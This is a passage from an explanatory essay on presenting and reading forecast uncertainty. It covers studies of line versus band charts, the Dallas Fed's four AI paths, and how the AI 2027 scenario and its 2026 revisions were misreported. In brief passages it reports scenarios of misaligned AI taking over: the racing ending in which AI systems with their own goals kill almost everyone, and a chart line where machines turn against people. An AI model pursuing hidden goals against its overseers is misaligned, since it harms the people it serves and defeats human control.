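Zou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter*, compared the two kinds of chart using temperature projections from 22 climate models. They recruited 480 American adults for their first experiment and analysed the answers of 440. Each participant saw one type of chart: all 22 lines, a selection of nine, a median line with a 95% band, or a median line with 95% and 50% bands. Some participants saw the models' real projections, and others saw artificial sets that were spread evenly, bunched in the middle like a bell curve, or split into two clusters. Everyone then picked the picture that best matched how the forecasts were arranged, and chose one of two high values as a realistic upper limit.

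People who saw all 22 lines were generally better at recognizing how the forecasts were arranged. Their advantage was largest for evenly spread forecasts, which they were an estimated 64 percentage points more likely to identify correctly than people who saw the double band. The double band led people to pick the bell curve more often when the forecasts were not arranged that way. The single band had a similar but less consistent effect.

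Part of the advantage of lines may come from the test. Zou and colleagues drew the answer options as lines too, which they acknowledge made the options easier to match to a chart of lines. That might explain why people who had seen lines did better even when the forecasts followed a bell curve. When the options were rows of dots for the year 2099, those people still tended to do better, but the difference was less clear.

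The result on range is firmer. In every comparison, people who saw a band were more likely to choose the lower of the two values as the upper limit. Readers seem to treat the outermost mark on a chart as the limit of what can happen, but a 95% band leaves out some outcomes by design. A 10–90% band for Lifland's August 2026 forecast of the Automated Coder would end in October 2070, and readers might take that as the latest possible date.

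Before the experiments, Zou and colleagues interviewed three experts who work with several models at once. One said that people often don't know whether the range around a value covers every result or is a statistical summary. The simplest remedy is to label the band "one chance in five of falling outside".

### How many lines to draw

Drawing every forecast soon becomes impractical, because a Monte Carlo run can produce ten thousand. *Multiple Forecast Visualizations (MFVs)* (Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues, 2022) tested charts of forecast COVID-19 deaths on readers. Their trust rose with the number of forecasts shown, then levelled off at around six to nine. They trusted simpler charts even more, including a single forecast or a 95% band. But the band was the most likely to lead them to predict a trend that didn't match what happened, so readers' trust is a poor way to choose between charts.

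An earlier study by Zou, Padilla and others, *Striking a Balance* (2026), tested charts between the two extremes. The researchers showed people five sets of 24 to 44 real COVID-19 forecasts without naming the disease, and asked them to click on the number of deaths they expected in four weeks. One chart showed every forecast. For another, the researchers grouped the forecasts into eight clusters by where they ended and showed one from each. Other charts merged the forecasts into common paths, showed their distribution at each date, or gave only a 95% band or an average.

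The eight-line chart worked best. In the first experiment, with 695 people, those who saw it missed the actual outcome by about 16% less than those who saw every line. They also rated their surprise at the outcome nine points lower on a 100-point scale. The researchers repeated the comparison with 389 new people because they had added this chart seven weeks after the others and its readers were younger. The improvement in accuracy shrank to 11% and was barely statistically significant, but the difference in surprise remained. People who saw a 95% band made about the same error as those who saw every line, but the ranges they gave contained the outcome less often. Differences in trust were small and inconsistent.

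The selection method may have contributed to this result. A lone outlier could form its own cluster and take up as much of the chart as a large group of forecasts that agreed. This helps when the majority is wrong, and the researchers had deliberately included several sets in which the forecasts diverged from the outcome. In the one set where most forecasts were close to the outcome, every type of chart worked well.

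For a Monte Carlo simulation, giving each line an equal share of the probability is better. The publisher can sort the runs by arrival date, divide them into nine equal groups and draw the middle run from each. Those runs fall at roughly the 6th, 17th, 28th and so on up to the 94th percentile. If four of the nine lines reach the milestone by 2030, readers can see that the chance is a little under a half. Zou and colleagues instead chose their nine climate projections in equal steps from the lowest to the highest. That is reasonable with 22 models, but with ten thousand runs it would give the single most extreme run one of the nine lines.

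Most AI forecasts have fewer than nine variants. In *Examining Interpretation Strategies for Multiple Forecast Visualizations with Two and Four Forecasts* (2026), Padilla and colleagues found that people reading charts with two or four forecasts relied partly on accidental features, such as the points where lines cross. A crossing point can look important when it only reflects the forecasts' different starting values or growth rates. A publisher with three variants can still draw all three, but should mark the date when each line reaches the milestone so that readers can compare those dates instead.

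A chart can also combine bands and lines. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* describes 152 weekly reports to governments and health committees. The reports used bands as their main display, but the forecasting team found it surprisingly useful to draw a few randomly chosen forecasts on top. This helped to stop readers from mistaking a band's edge for a possible course of the epidemic. The edge joins values from different forecasts at different dates, so it may not match any single forecast. This finding comes from the team's practical experience, as they had no capacity to test readers formally.

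### Making some lines thicker or fainter

A publisher who thinks some variants deserve more attention can draw them thicker or darker. Zou and colleagues tested this in a second experiment, analysing answers from 796 of the 900 people they recruited. Everyone saw nine lines, which varied in width in some charts and in opacity in others, with five strengths of each. The researchers emphasized forecasts that were close to many others in 2099 and played down the isolated ones.

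Neither kind of weighting much changed how people perceived the arrangement of the forecasts. Only one of 60 comparisons with the unweighted chart showed a clear improvement, which could easily be chance. Fading did affect the perceived range. When the faintest lines had 26% opacity, people were less likely to choose the higher upper limit. The drop was 23 percentage points when the forecasts formed two clusters. Fading the lines further, to 10%, had a smaller and less certain effect, which is odd if faintness alone was responsible. Visibility doesn't explain the result, because only 2% of participants said they couldn't see the two faintest lines. Changing the line width had no consistent effect on the perceived range.

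One chart in *Striking a Balance* used darker lines for paths that more forecasts followed. With this chart, people's ranges contained the outcome less often than when they saw every forecast drawn alike. One participant said, "I used the upper and lower darkest lines to establish my range." When the researchers removed the shading in the second experiment, people did better than those who saw every forecast, but they gave much wider ranges and trusted the chart less.

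Readers therefore seem to take a faint line as an unlikely one. A publisher who has given the variants probabilities can make the likelier lines more opaque, but one who has declined to should draw every line alike. Weighting lines by how many others are nearby is risky for AI forecasts, because runs of one model will cluster whether or not the model is right.

### Three misreadings

Readers can also mistake a range of uncertainty for a definite forecast. In *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, Joslyn and Savelli (2021) describe a weather forecast they had tested, which had one bracket for the daytime high and another for the night-time low. Each bracket showed the range that would contain that temperature with 80% probability. Although a prominent key explained each number, 36% of participants thought that the top of the bracket was the day's high and the bottom was the night's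 low. This mistake affected their decisions about when to issue heat and freeze warnings.

The researchers tried broken lines, blurred ends, a bracket facing the other way, a key inside the forecast and a line showing the actual change from day to night, but people made the mistake at about the same rate each time. It almost disappeared when the researchers replaced the picture with text giving the same information, which 94% of people understood. Experience doesn't reliably prevent this kind of error. In another study that Joslyn and Savelli cite, a third of professional weather forecasters took a darker colour to mean more rain when it meant a higher chance of rain.

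Someone used to project plans could make the same mistake with a bar from June 2027 to October 2070 marked "Automated Coder, 80% range", reading it as a rollout that begins in 2027 and finishes in 2070. The evidence suggests that dotted edges wouldn't help much, so the publisher should print a sentence: "There is an 80% chance that it arrives, all at once, between these dates."

The second misreading comes from hurricane maps that draw a sample of the paths a storm might take. Joslyn and Savelli report that in experiments by Padilla and colleagues, people expected more damage at a place if a line crossed it. The position of each line is partly due to chance, so a town between two lines may be in as much danger as a town under one. These maps still have an advantage over the "cone of uncertainty", because many people take the cone's widening border to mean that the storm itself will grow.

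In an AI forecast, a date that matters to the reader takes the place of their town. Suppose a safety programme's funding ends in December 2028, and one of nine sampled lines reaches the milestone that month. The programme's manager may think that month is especially dangerous, though another sample of nine would have put the lines elsewhere. Readers of the three rows in the running example could make a similar mistake and think 2029 is safe because no line reaches 1,728 hours that year, though nobody has said so. Printing the chance of arrival by the end of each year would give the manager a better number to use.

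McMahon, Stauffacher and Knutti (2015), in *The unseen uncertainties in climate change*, examined a third misreading through 43 interviews, each lasting about 50 minutes, on a well-known IPCC graph of warming over the 21st century. The graph's coloured lines showed different emissions scenarios, and the shading around each line showed how much climate models' projections differed. Three interviewees were climate scientists, and the other 40 included members of parliament, officials, journalists, designers and academics.

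These 40 readers were fairly good at reading a temperature off a line, but none could clearly separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Many thought each coloured line was a different model and attributed the whole spread to errors in the models, and some concluded that the data were meaningless. Much of the spread actually came from what people might choose to emit, which is the part that policymakers can change. Many readers also assumed that the lowest line was the best available outcome, when it was an idealized case in which greenhouse gas concentrations stayed at their 2000 level. The study shows that highly educated people make these mistakes, but we can't tell from a small sample of volunteers how common they are among policymakers.

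An AI forecast chart poses the same difficulty if one line assumes that governments slow development, another assumes that they don't, and each has a band for the unknown doubling time. The IPCC graph used colour for one kind of uncertainty and shading for the other, and that wasn't enough. The publisher could also write "this gap depends on what governments decide" between the lines and "we don't know the doubling time" on each band, but would need to test whether those labels are enough.

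### The Dallas Fed's four lines

A chart from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, part of the US central banking system, can be misread in all three ways. *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* (Wynne and Derr, June 2025) charts US economic output per person from 1870 to 2024 and adds four possible paths to 2050.

| Line | Assumption | Wynne and Derr's view |
|---|---|---|
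| Orange | Output per person keeps growing at about 1.9% a year | One view of AI's likely impact |
| Green | AI adds 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade | "More reasonable" than the extremes |
| Red | Machines become able to produce everything, and scarcity ends | Little evidence to support much weight |
| Purple | Machines turn against people, and humanity dies out | Little evidence to support much weight |

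The last column comes from the article, and the chart often circulated without it. In *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, the political scientist Richey took the red and purple lines as a sign that speculation had replaced evidence at the central bank. Richey was right that nobody had modelled those lines, which Wynne and Derr call hypothetical, but did not mention that Wynne and Derr had also advised against putting much weight on them.

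Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* did report that advice, but its headline mentions three futures and its text describes four. It called the green line the most plausible future "according to Fed economists", though Wynne and Derr had only called it more reasonable than the two extremes, and had said that their views were not the bank's. Richey gives the green line's boost as 0.2%, and Moneywise says it lifts growth from 1.9% to 2.1%, so the chart may not have shown the 0.3-point figure clearly. These are only two readers, and both were arguing for something, but their mistakes are worth testing for.

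Readers who mistake a range for a forecast could see the red and purple lines as the upper and lower limits of what the bank expects. Readers who react to a line near their own date could focus on the late 2020s because, as Richey describes it, the extreme lines diverge from the trend soon after 2027, although Wynne and Derr gave no reason for any particular year. Readers like McMahon's might blame the enormous spread on economists' poor models, when it also depends on how people develop and regulate AI.

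Readers of the chart also have to decide how much weight to give each line. A reader who treated the four lines as equally likely, one of the rules Sarma (2025) describes for acting on conflicting forecasts, would put the chance of extinction at 25%. By comparison, Moneywise cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% for extremely bad long-run outcomes, including extinction.

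Most of the serious disagreement falls between the green line and the red one, where the chart shows nothing. Wynne and Derr took their 0.3 points from the bottom of a range published by Goldman Sachs economists. The range went up to 3 points, with a median of 1.5. Over ten years, a boost of 0.3 points a year would leave output per person about 3% above trend, compared with about 16% for the median and about 34% for the top of the range. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), writing for the Anthropic Institute, modelled a more radical path, in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the economy grows by 15% a year. Readers of the Dallas chart see one tiny effect and two extreme ones, and could conclude that nobody expects anything in between.

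A clearer version would have a main panel with the trend and Goldman's low, median and high figures, each labelled with its assumption. The two hypothetical paths could go in a smaller panel titled "Extreme cases: little evidence for either". Extinction might be better described in a sentence than drawn as a line. If nobody is alive, output per person is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, but a line falling to zero would show it as zero.

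### Testing two drafts

The experiments described here used climate, disease and weather forecasts, and readers may bring different expectations to a chart about AI. A publisher can check how readers interpret its own chart by testing two drafts before release. McMahon and colleagues recommend testing graphs on members of the intended audience. A few interviews are a good start, because people who explain a chart aloud reveal mistakes that its designers would not think to ask about. An experiment can then measure how common those mistakes are and whether a new draft reduces them.

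The two drafts should differ in one respect, such as a band in one and separate lines in the other. The publisher assigns each reader at random to only one draft, because a reader who saw both would already know from the first that the subject is uncertainty. For the same reason, Joslyn and Savelli advise starting with an open question. Many studies have failed to detect that readers mistake the chart for a definite forecast, because the researchers told participants beforehand that it showed uncertainty. If people usually see the chart without its article, the test should show it that way too.

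For a chart of the running example, the questions might be:

| Question | Answer to look for |
|---|---|
| What does this chart show? | Possible dates under different assumptions, not a schedule |
| What does the middle line assume? | The horizon doubles every four months |
| Which date do the authors think is most likely? | They don't say |
| What chance do you give to 1,728 hours by the end of 2028? | No right answer; compare the two drafts |

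The third question needs "they don't say" among its options, or readers will have to invent a central case. Asking people to read a value off a line can't replace the second question, since McMahon's interviewees could do that without understanding what the lines were. Asking whether the chart was clear can't replace it either, because in one study that Joslyn and Savelli describe, how well people thought they understood a set of graphs was largely unrelated to how well they actually did.

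The number of readers depends on how small an improvement the publisher wants to detect. If a share p₁ of readers answer correctly with one draft and p₂ with the other, the number needed for each draft is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a rise from 50% to 65% correct, n is 7.84 × 0.4775 ÷ 0.0225, or about 166, and a slightly more exact formula gives 170. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% would take nearly 390 readers per draft. Detecting an effect as large as the one Joslyn and Savelli found when they replaced the bracket with text would take about 30.

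Some readers will fail attention checks. Zou and colleagues lost 8% of participants in one experiment and 12% in the other, so a publisher who needs 170 per draft should recruit about 190. *Striking a Balance* paid participants $16 an hour. At that rate, a five-minute test with 380 people costs about $500, plus the recruiting platform's fee. An online panel is suitable for testing a chart aimed at the public, but a chart aimed at policy advisers should be tested on at least some advisers.

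The publisher should decide in advance which question matters most, because with four independent questions, each tested at the 5% level, there is a 19% chance that at least one will show a difference by luck. The last question in the table needs a separate calculation because its answers are percentages rather than right or wrong. If those answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, 170 readers per draft are enough to detect a difference of about eight points in the average. A difference that large would be a warning that the drawing is affecting readers' answers, since both drafts contain the same forecasts.

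Writing the expected answers can expose a problem before anyone takes the test. If readers were asked which of the four Dallas lines the authors think is most likely, a careful reader of the article could rule out red and purple but would have trouble choosing between orange and green. Wynne and Derr would have had to decide on the answer themselves before they could mark anyone else's wrong.

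## Writing the headline, setting the default and revising the forecast

A forecast's title usually has room for only one date, even if the forecast contains several. The AI Futures Project put a year in the title of *AI 2027*, gave the story two endings, made one author's settings the default on its website, and then revised its dates several times. Readers misunderstood each of these decisions. The group's published old forecasts show where the misunderstandings came from, and that the group caused some of them itself.

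### The year in the title

When the authors began writing in 2024, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that could automate essentially all human work was roughly 2027. By publication in April 2025, it had moved to 2028. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a launch-day post, the blogger Scott Alexander, who had rewritten the story to make it more engaging, said they kept the 2027 date because it was still Kokotajlo's single most likely year and changing it would be annoying. Lifland explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that moving the takeoff to 2028 or 2029 would have meant reworking much of the plot.

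The other authors had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander therefore suggested reading the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", meaning one with about a one-in-five chance of events moving that fast or faster. On the scenario's own page, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, called it their "best guess" and said that their goal was predictive accuracy. The two descriptions sound incompatible, but the most likely year can still be an unlikely one. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone these chances:

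| By end of 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 16% | 14% | 12% | 10% | 44% |

A reader who sees only "2027" can't tell that it is the mode, that the median is 2030, or that there is an 80% chance the milestone won't arrive by the end of 2027.

Lifland told AXRP that the name had helped make people focus on timelines more than the authors had anticipated. Some readers fixated on exactly 2027, and some were annoyed that the year wasn't the authors' median. He still thought many people had moved in the right direction, towards believing powerful AI could arrive soon. The scenario got about as much attention as he had expected at the 90th percentile, though nobody can say how much of that was due to the year in the title.

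In November 2025, more than seven months after publication, the authors explained in a note added to the foreword that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. They could have made this clear from the start with a subtitle such as "our most likely year, with about a one-in-five chance of going this fast".

The group's next big scenario, *AI 2040*, has the same kind of title, but the year is a recommendation rather than a forecast. The scenario proposes slowing AI research so that superintelligence doesn't arrive until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Readers who compare only the two titles could wrongly conclude that the group has pushed its forecast back by 13 years.

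### What the two endings varied

In one ending of *AI 2027*, the leading company keeps racing against China, and AI systems with goals of their own kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months, switches to a safer way of building AI and keeps control. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the racing ending first. They say they added the slowdown ending because they wanted a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises, and that neither ending is a recommendation.

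Lifland gave AXRP further reasons for writing more than one ending. The authors wanted to show what success would require and to appeal to more kinds of reader. They also worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were. When writing the hopeful ending, they tried to find a version in which success didn't depend on making AI safe within two or three months, but couldn't find one that seemed realistic.

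A second ending shows that the authors were unsure whether the story would end in disaster, but not that they were unsure about the date, because both endings branch from a story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. If anything, using the same year in both makes it look more certain. To show doubt about timing, the authors would have needed a branch in which the takeoff came later, which would have required the rewriting they had wanted to avoid.

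News coverage often dropped one of the endings. AI Futures Project lists a headline from the business magazine Inc. that begins "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027". The extinction in the story happens in 2030, and only in one ending. Lifland himself estimates that a misaligned AI would have less than a 50% chance of killing all humans.

Lifland also pointed out that a story made of the most likely events is misleading. If a drastic event has a 3% chance each month, the most likely version of any month leaves it out. But over two years, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. The authors included some surprises to try to allow for this, but Lifland thought they had probably included too few.

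### Checking the January 2026 correction

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a correction to newspaper reports that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast of doom. The project said the articles had compared an old mode (the single most likely date) with the date the new model gives at median parameters, credited Lifland's dates to Kokotajlo, and implied that the authors had been confident about 2027.

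The Guardian was among the newspapers named, and the Irish Examiner also ran its article as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The complaint about confidence is only partly fair, because the article says that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some of the authors had longer timelines. The complaint about mixed statistics is justified, because the article then says that the authors expect autonomous coding in the early 2030s "as opposed to 2027". The complaint about whose view it was is also justified. The article opens with one expert who "has rolled back his timeline", but Kokotajlo's own median for the Automated Coder was late 2029. The article also quotes him saying that the group's timelines were already longer than 2027 at publication, which undermines its comparison.

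Comparing only comparable forecasts gives a smaller delay for Kokotajlo. In the last three rows, AGI means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

| Comparison | April 2025 | Early 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The article's, for autonomous coding | 2027 (most likely year) | Early 2030s (model at Lifland's settings) | About 4 years |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
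| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years |
| Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI | 2027 | 2028 or 2029 | 1–2 years |

The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later, but they overstated the change for the man in the headline. Their figure happens to be close to the change in Lifland's forecast.

The publisher made this mistake easy to make. In the first paragraph of its December announcement, the AI Futures Project said that the new model put full coding automation about 3–5 years later than the old one. It then called this a shift in "our median". It explained only much further down that the comparison used Lifland's settings, and Lifland's own forecast had moved by less, from 2030 to mid-2032. A journalist who repeated the opening would have reported roughly the delay that the Guardian did.

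Some coverage also misreported the cause. The title of eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) attributes the delay to the progress of AI. But the group said that improvements to its model had changed its views more than new evidence had. It traced a five-year gap between the two models to four sources:

| Source of the later date | Approximate effect |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before coding is automated | 2 years |
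| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year |
| Updated parameter values | 1 year |

Slower-than-expected growth in time horizons accounted for 0.6 years of the delay in the last row. Most of the delay was therefore a correction to the old forecast, whose timeline had been too short from the start.

The AI Futures Project emailed the contact address of each publication. In a comment under the project's correction, one of its members reported that only one publication had replied, and that it denied any error. Another commenter advised writing directly to the journalists and their editors. That might have worked better, but anyone publishing a forecast is wise to assume that the first round of coverage will stand.

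### Choosing the website's default

The site had shown Lifland's settings by default because he was the model's first author, and a note at the top left explained whose they were. Lifland thought newspapers credited them to Kokotajlo anyway because Kokotajlo is better known. The group switched the default to Kokotajlo's settings, so people who ignored the note and credited him would be correct.

The new default gives visitors the earlier of the two authors' dates, so someone who looks no further may take it for the whole group's view. The AI Futures Project's landing page now avoids this by showing the team's probability distributions for the automation of software engineering together. This is better when the authors disagree, because a visitor can't copy one curve without seeing that there are others.

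A default matters even when no famous author is involved. Suppose a publisher put the running example online with a slider for the doubling time, set initially to four months. Every visitor would first see December 2028, and that date would become the central case even if the publisher hadn't intended one. The page could instead open with all three rows and show the slider only to visitors who ask for it.

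### Three revisions in 2026

The group revised its forecasts in April, August and November. The dates in this table are medians for the Automated Coder, except in the last row.

| Revision | Kokotajlo | Lifland | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | METR's data, the doubling time, Kokotajlo's threshold |
| August | November 2027 | January 2030 | The method and the condition |
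| November | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027 | The milestone |

In April the AI Futures Project reported that coding agents had improved faster than it expected. Kokotajlo and Lifland both shortened their median estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon that an Automated Coder needs from three years of work to one. That removes about 1.6 doublings, which would bring his date forward by about six months if each doubling took four months, and by less if doublings are getting faster. A good part of the change in his date therefore came from a judgement about what an Automated Coder must be able to do.

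In August, Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that they had never been clear about whether their forecast dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Their supplementary material implied that the dates did, but some of them had assumed the opposite. The group decided that all its forecasts would from then on assume development as fast as is technically feasible, and edited the old material to match. The median dates moved about half a year earlier, and readers can't tell how much of this came from the new assumption. Readers now need the text from before the edit to know what the April forecast meant at the time.

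The November revision was the largest. A Superhuman AI Researcher is harder to build than an Automated Coder and arrives later in the group's model. Lifland had forecast the Automated Coder for January 2030 and now expected the harder milestone in 2027, so his forecast moved at least two years earlier in under three months. Yet in August the authors had written that they felt "somewhat more confident" than before.

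### A headline that named 2027 again

The title of the November post is "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Lifland and colleagues used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the recent acceleration | February 2027 |
| Extending the trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
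| Extending how much each gain in capability speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| A small model by Tom Davidson, if improving software alone is enough for runaway progress | Some time in 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

Most of the dates fall in 2027, but the headline omits two qualifications in the text, which says that the milestone will "likely" arrive that year if nobody substantially slows development. The words "after all" also suggest a return to the claim in the title of *AI 2027*, but the new claim is much stronger. In April 2025, 2027 was the most likely year, though most of its authors thought the milestone would probably come later. In November 2026, they thought it more likely than not to arrive in 2027. A reader who had learned to discount the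 first title would therefore be wrong to discount the new headline in the same way.

The headline "A superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers slow down" would be about as long as the published one. It names a milestone that the authors define and keeps both the probability and the condition.

Another figure in the post was as easy to misread as the headline. The authors inferred from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put this speed-up five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives this correctly in its main text and keeps the condition about a slowdown. Its summary line, however, gives five months as the shift forward in the predicted date for a superhuman AI researcher. Kokotajlo had previously given that milestone a 50% chance of arriving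 before 2029, so his date had moved by about a year or more. A publisher who reports both gaps from a scenario's schedule and changes from an earlier forecast should state the starting point for each figure.

### When the evidence surprises the model

Lifland and colleagues report that even Kokotajlo's August distribution, their most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November, so either something unlikely had happened or the model was wrong.

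Bayes' rule shows how far such a surprise should lower trust in a model. Suppose a forecaster was 90% sure that the model was sound. If the model gave the observation a 4% chance and a faster alternative gave it a 30% chance, the forecaster should now be only about 55% sure of the model (0.9 × 4% = 3.6%, 0.1 × 30% = 3%, and 3.6 ÷ 6.6 ≈ 55%). The surprise would count for less if the speed-up turned out to be smaller than the estimated 1.7.

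The authors concluded that something in the model was wrong and listed possible explanations without settling on one. In the meantime, they kept the model and discarded the runs that didn't match the new evidence. This is a reasonable stopgap, but it would leave fewer than 400 of 10,000 runs, all with unusual combinations of parameter values. Requiring the runs to match an estimate for May as well made the forecast dates later. The February 2027 date therefore depends heavily on which observations the authors used to filter the runs, and it deserves less weight than its place at the top of the table suggests.

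Other forecasters revised their timelines at the same time, in response to METR's report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collected new predictions from several of them, along with the views of many sceptics. Because these forecasters were all responding to the same report, their agreement adds little evidence beyond it.

### Comparing one version with the next

The confusion of 2026 suggests that a publisher announcing a revision should compare dates for the same milestone, from the same forecaster, using the same statistic and the same assumptions about policy. If one of these has to change, the publisher can give the new forecast in both the old and new terms. In November, for example, publishing a revised date for the Automated Coder beside the one for the Superhuman AI Researcher would have let readers see exactly how much the forecast had changed.

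The publisher should also change one thing at a time and print the resulting date after each change. Suppose that in June 2027 the publisher in the running example measures a horizon of 108 hours. It now prefers a doubling time of three months instead of four, and it decides that a horizon of 864 hours would be enough for the job, instead of 1,728.

| Step | Doublings left | Months left | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
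| Forecast from December 2026 | | | December 2028 |
| Add the new measurement | 4 | 16 | October 2028 |
| Shorten the doubling time to 3 months | 4 | 12 | June 2028 |
| Lower the threshold to 864 hours | 3 | 9 | March 2028 |

An announcement that "our forecast has moved nine months earlier" would be true, but readers would probably assume that AI had progressed nine months faster than expected, when the new measurement accounts for only two of those months. Taking the steps in a different order would divide the nine months a little differently, so the publisher should use the same order in every revision.

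All of this requires keeping the old versions. The AI Futures Project does this well, saving each forecast under the author's name and the date, so it could look up what Kokotajlo's August distribution had implied about November. It also published a history of Kokotajlo's medians since 2018 and Lifland's since 2021. In that history, Kokotajlo's median for AGI falls from 2070 to 2027 and then rises to the end of 2030, so a reader who knew only the last change would have a poor idea of the record.

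### Why a set without weights is hard to score

The dates predicted by the six methods in the November post span well over a year. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in February 2027, September 2027 or mid-2028, someone will be able to point to a method that predicted it. A set of variants therefore can't be right or wrong until somebody assigns weights to them, though this is no reason to publish fewer methods.

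The logarithmic score shows the problem. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect score is 0, and worse forecasts get more negative scores. Suppose the publisher in the running example had recorded the earlier chances of 40%, 35% and 25% for the three periods, and a bolder rival had recorded 70%, 20% and 10%.

| When the horizon reaches 1,728 hours | Publisher (40/35/25) | Rival (70/20/10) | Equal shares | Best variant chosen afterwards |
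|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before September 2028 | −0.92 | −0.36 | −1.10 | 0 |
| September 2028 to September 2029 | −1.05 | −1.61 | −1.10 | 0 |
| Later or never | −1.39 | −2.30 | −1.10 | 0 |

The last column describes a publisher who gave no weights and later says "our middle case was right". Choosing the winner afterwards is equivalent to giving it a weight of 100%, so the score is always perfect and carries no information. Giving every variant an equal weight is fairer, but that score is also the same for every outcome. Forecasters can earn a better score by knowing more only under the methods in the first two columns.

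The logarithmic score also encourages honesty. A publisher who believes 40/35/25 expects to score −1.08 by reporting those numbers and −1.28 by copying the rival's more confident ones. But the publisher expects to beat equal shares by only about 0.02, so it would take many forecasts to show that the publisher's weights were better than equal ones. A single outcome is much stronger evidence about a confident forecast. A forecaster who gave 4% to something that then happens scores −3.22, compared with −1.61 for one who gave it 20%.

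Lifland and colleagues explain that in August each author assigned weights to three methods before the model combined them, so there is a recorded forecast to score. The November authors also published overall forecasts beside their list of methods. They gave a 35–65% chance that an AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. If one author said 35% and another 65%, one will score −0.43 and the other −1.05 whether or not such an AI arrives by then. The range can't be scored as a group forecast, but each author's number can be scored if it is attributed to them.

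### Grading AI 2027 against events

A scenario that gives no probabilities can still be graded by comparing its pace with that of real events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) did this in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, where a pace of 1 means events were on schedule and 0.5 means they moved half as fast. The scenario predicted that the best score on a coding benchmark would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, so it rose about a fifth as much as predicted. OpenAI's annualized revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.

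They summarized the pace as roughly 65%, a figure they got by combining predictions by category. Treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, which they reported but considered a worse guide. They may well be right, but a publisher who chooses the averaging method before the results come in won't have to defend the choice afterwards.

The time-horizon prediction shows how a second version can make a forecast look more accurate. The forecasters had shared a graph with a curve that contained an error and wasn't a real run of their model. Horizons grew at 0.66 times the pace predicted by that curve, but at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central run of the model from April 2025. Critics can use the first figure to say that progress was a third slower than forecast, while supporters can use the second to say that it was on schedule. The graph should count as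 the public forecast because it is what readers saw in 2025, but the comparison with the model run is a better test of the model. Lifland and Kokotajlo printed both comparisons, which lets readers decide.

Grades, like forecasts, are comparable only when they cover the same things. By August the authors' estimate of the pace had risen to between 70% and 90%. They had new data, but they had also dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, where progress had been slow. Removing out-of-date predictions is reasonable, and they disclosed it, but some of the apparent acceleration may come from that change.

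Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research are even less stable. The speedup was behind the scenario's schedule in the February grading and well behind in August, but in November the authors put it five months ahead. Part of this reversal is probably real, but such a large swing in three months also suggests that nobody can yet measure the speedup well.

The authors use the grades to make new forecasts as well as to judge their past ones. The scenario's takeoff lasts from the start to the end of 2027, or from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those figures become about 32 and 51 months, which moves the takeoff to between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing and staff moves it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In August, Kokotajlo used a pace of 75% to estimate that an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and moved his forecast one month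 earlier as a result.

Outsiders have also graded the scenario. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and Todd himself with 18 months of progress. He found most of them too slow and ranked *AI 2027* among the most accurate. His overall figure for its pace, 70–90%, comes from its own authors, but his revenue comparison is an independent check. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

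Todd adds that the scenario was a modal forecast, meaning it described the most likely course of events. If a forecaster's most likely date is earlier than their median date, events should turn out slower than the scenario more than half the time, even when the forecaster's probabilities are exactly right. A pace of 70–90% is therefore not evidence that the authors were too aggressive. Testing that would require scoring each author's probability distributions, published with the scenario, separately.

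## Using the variants in a risk assessment or a decision
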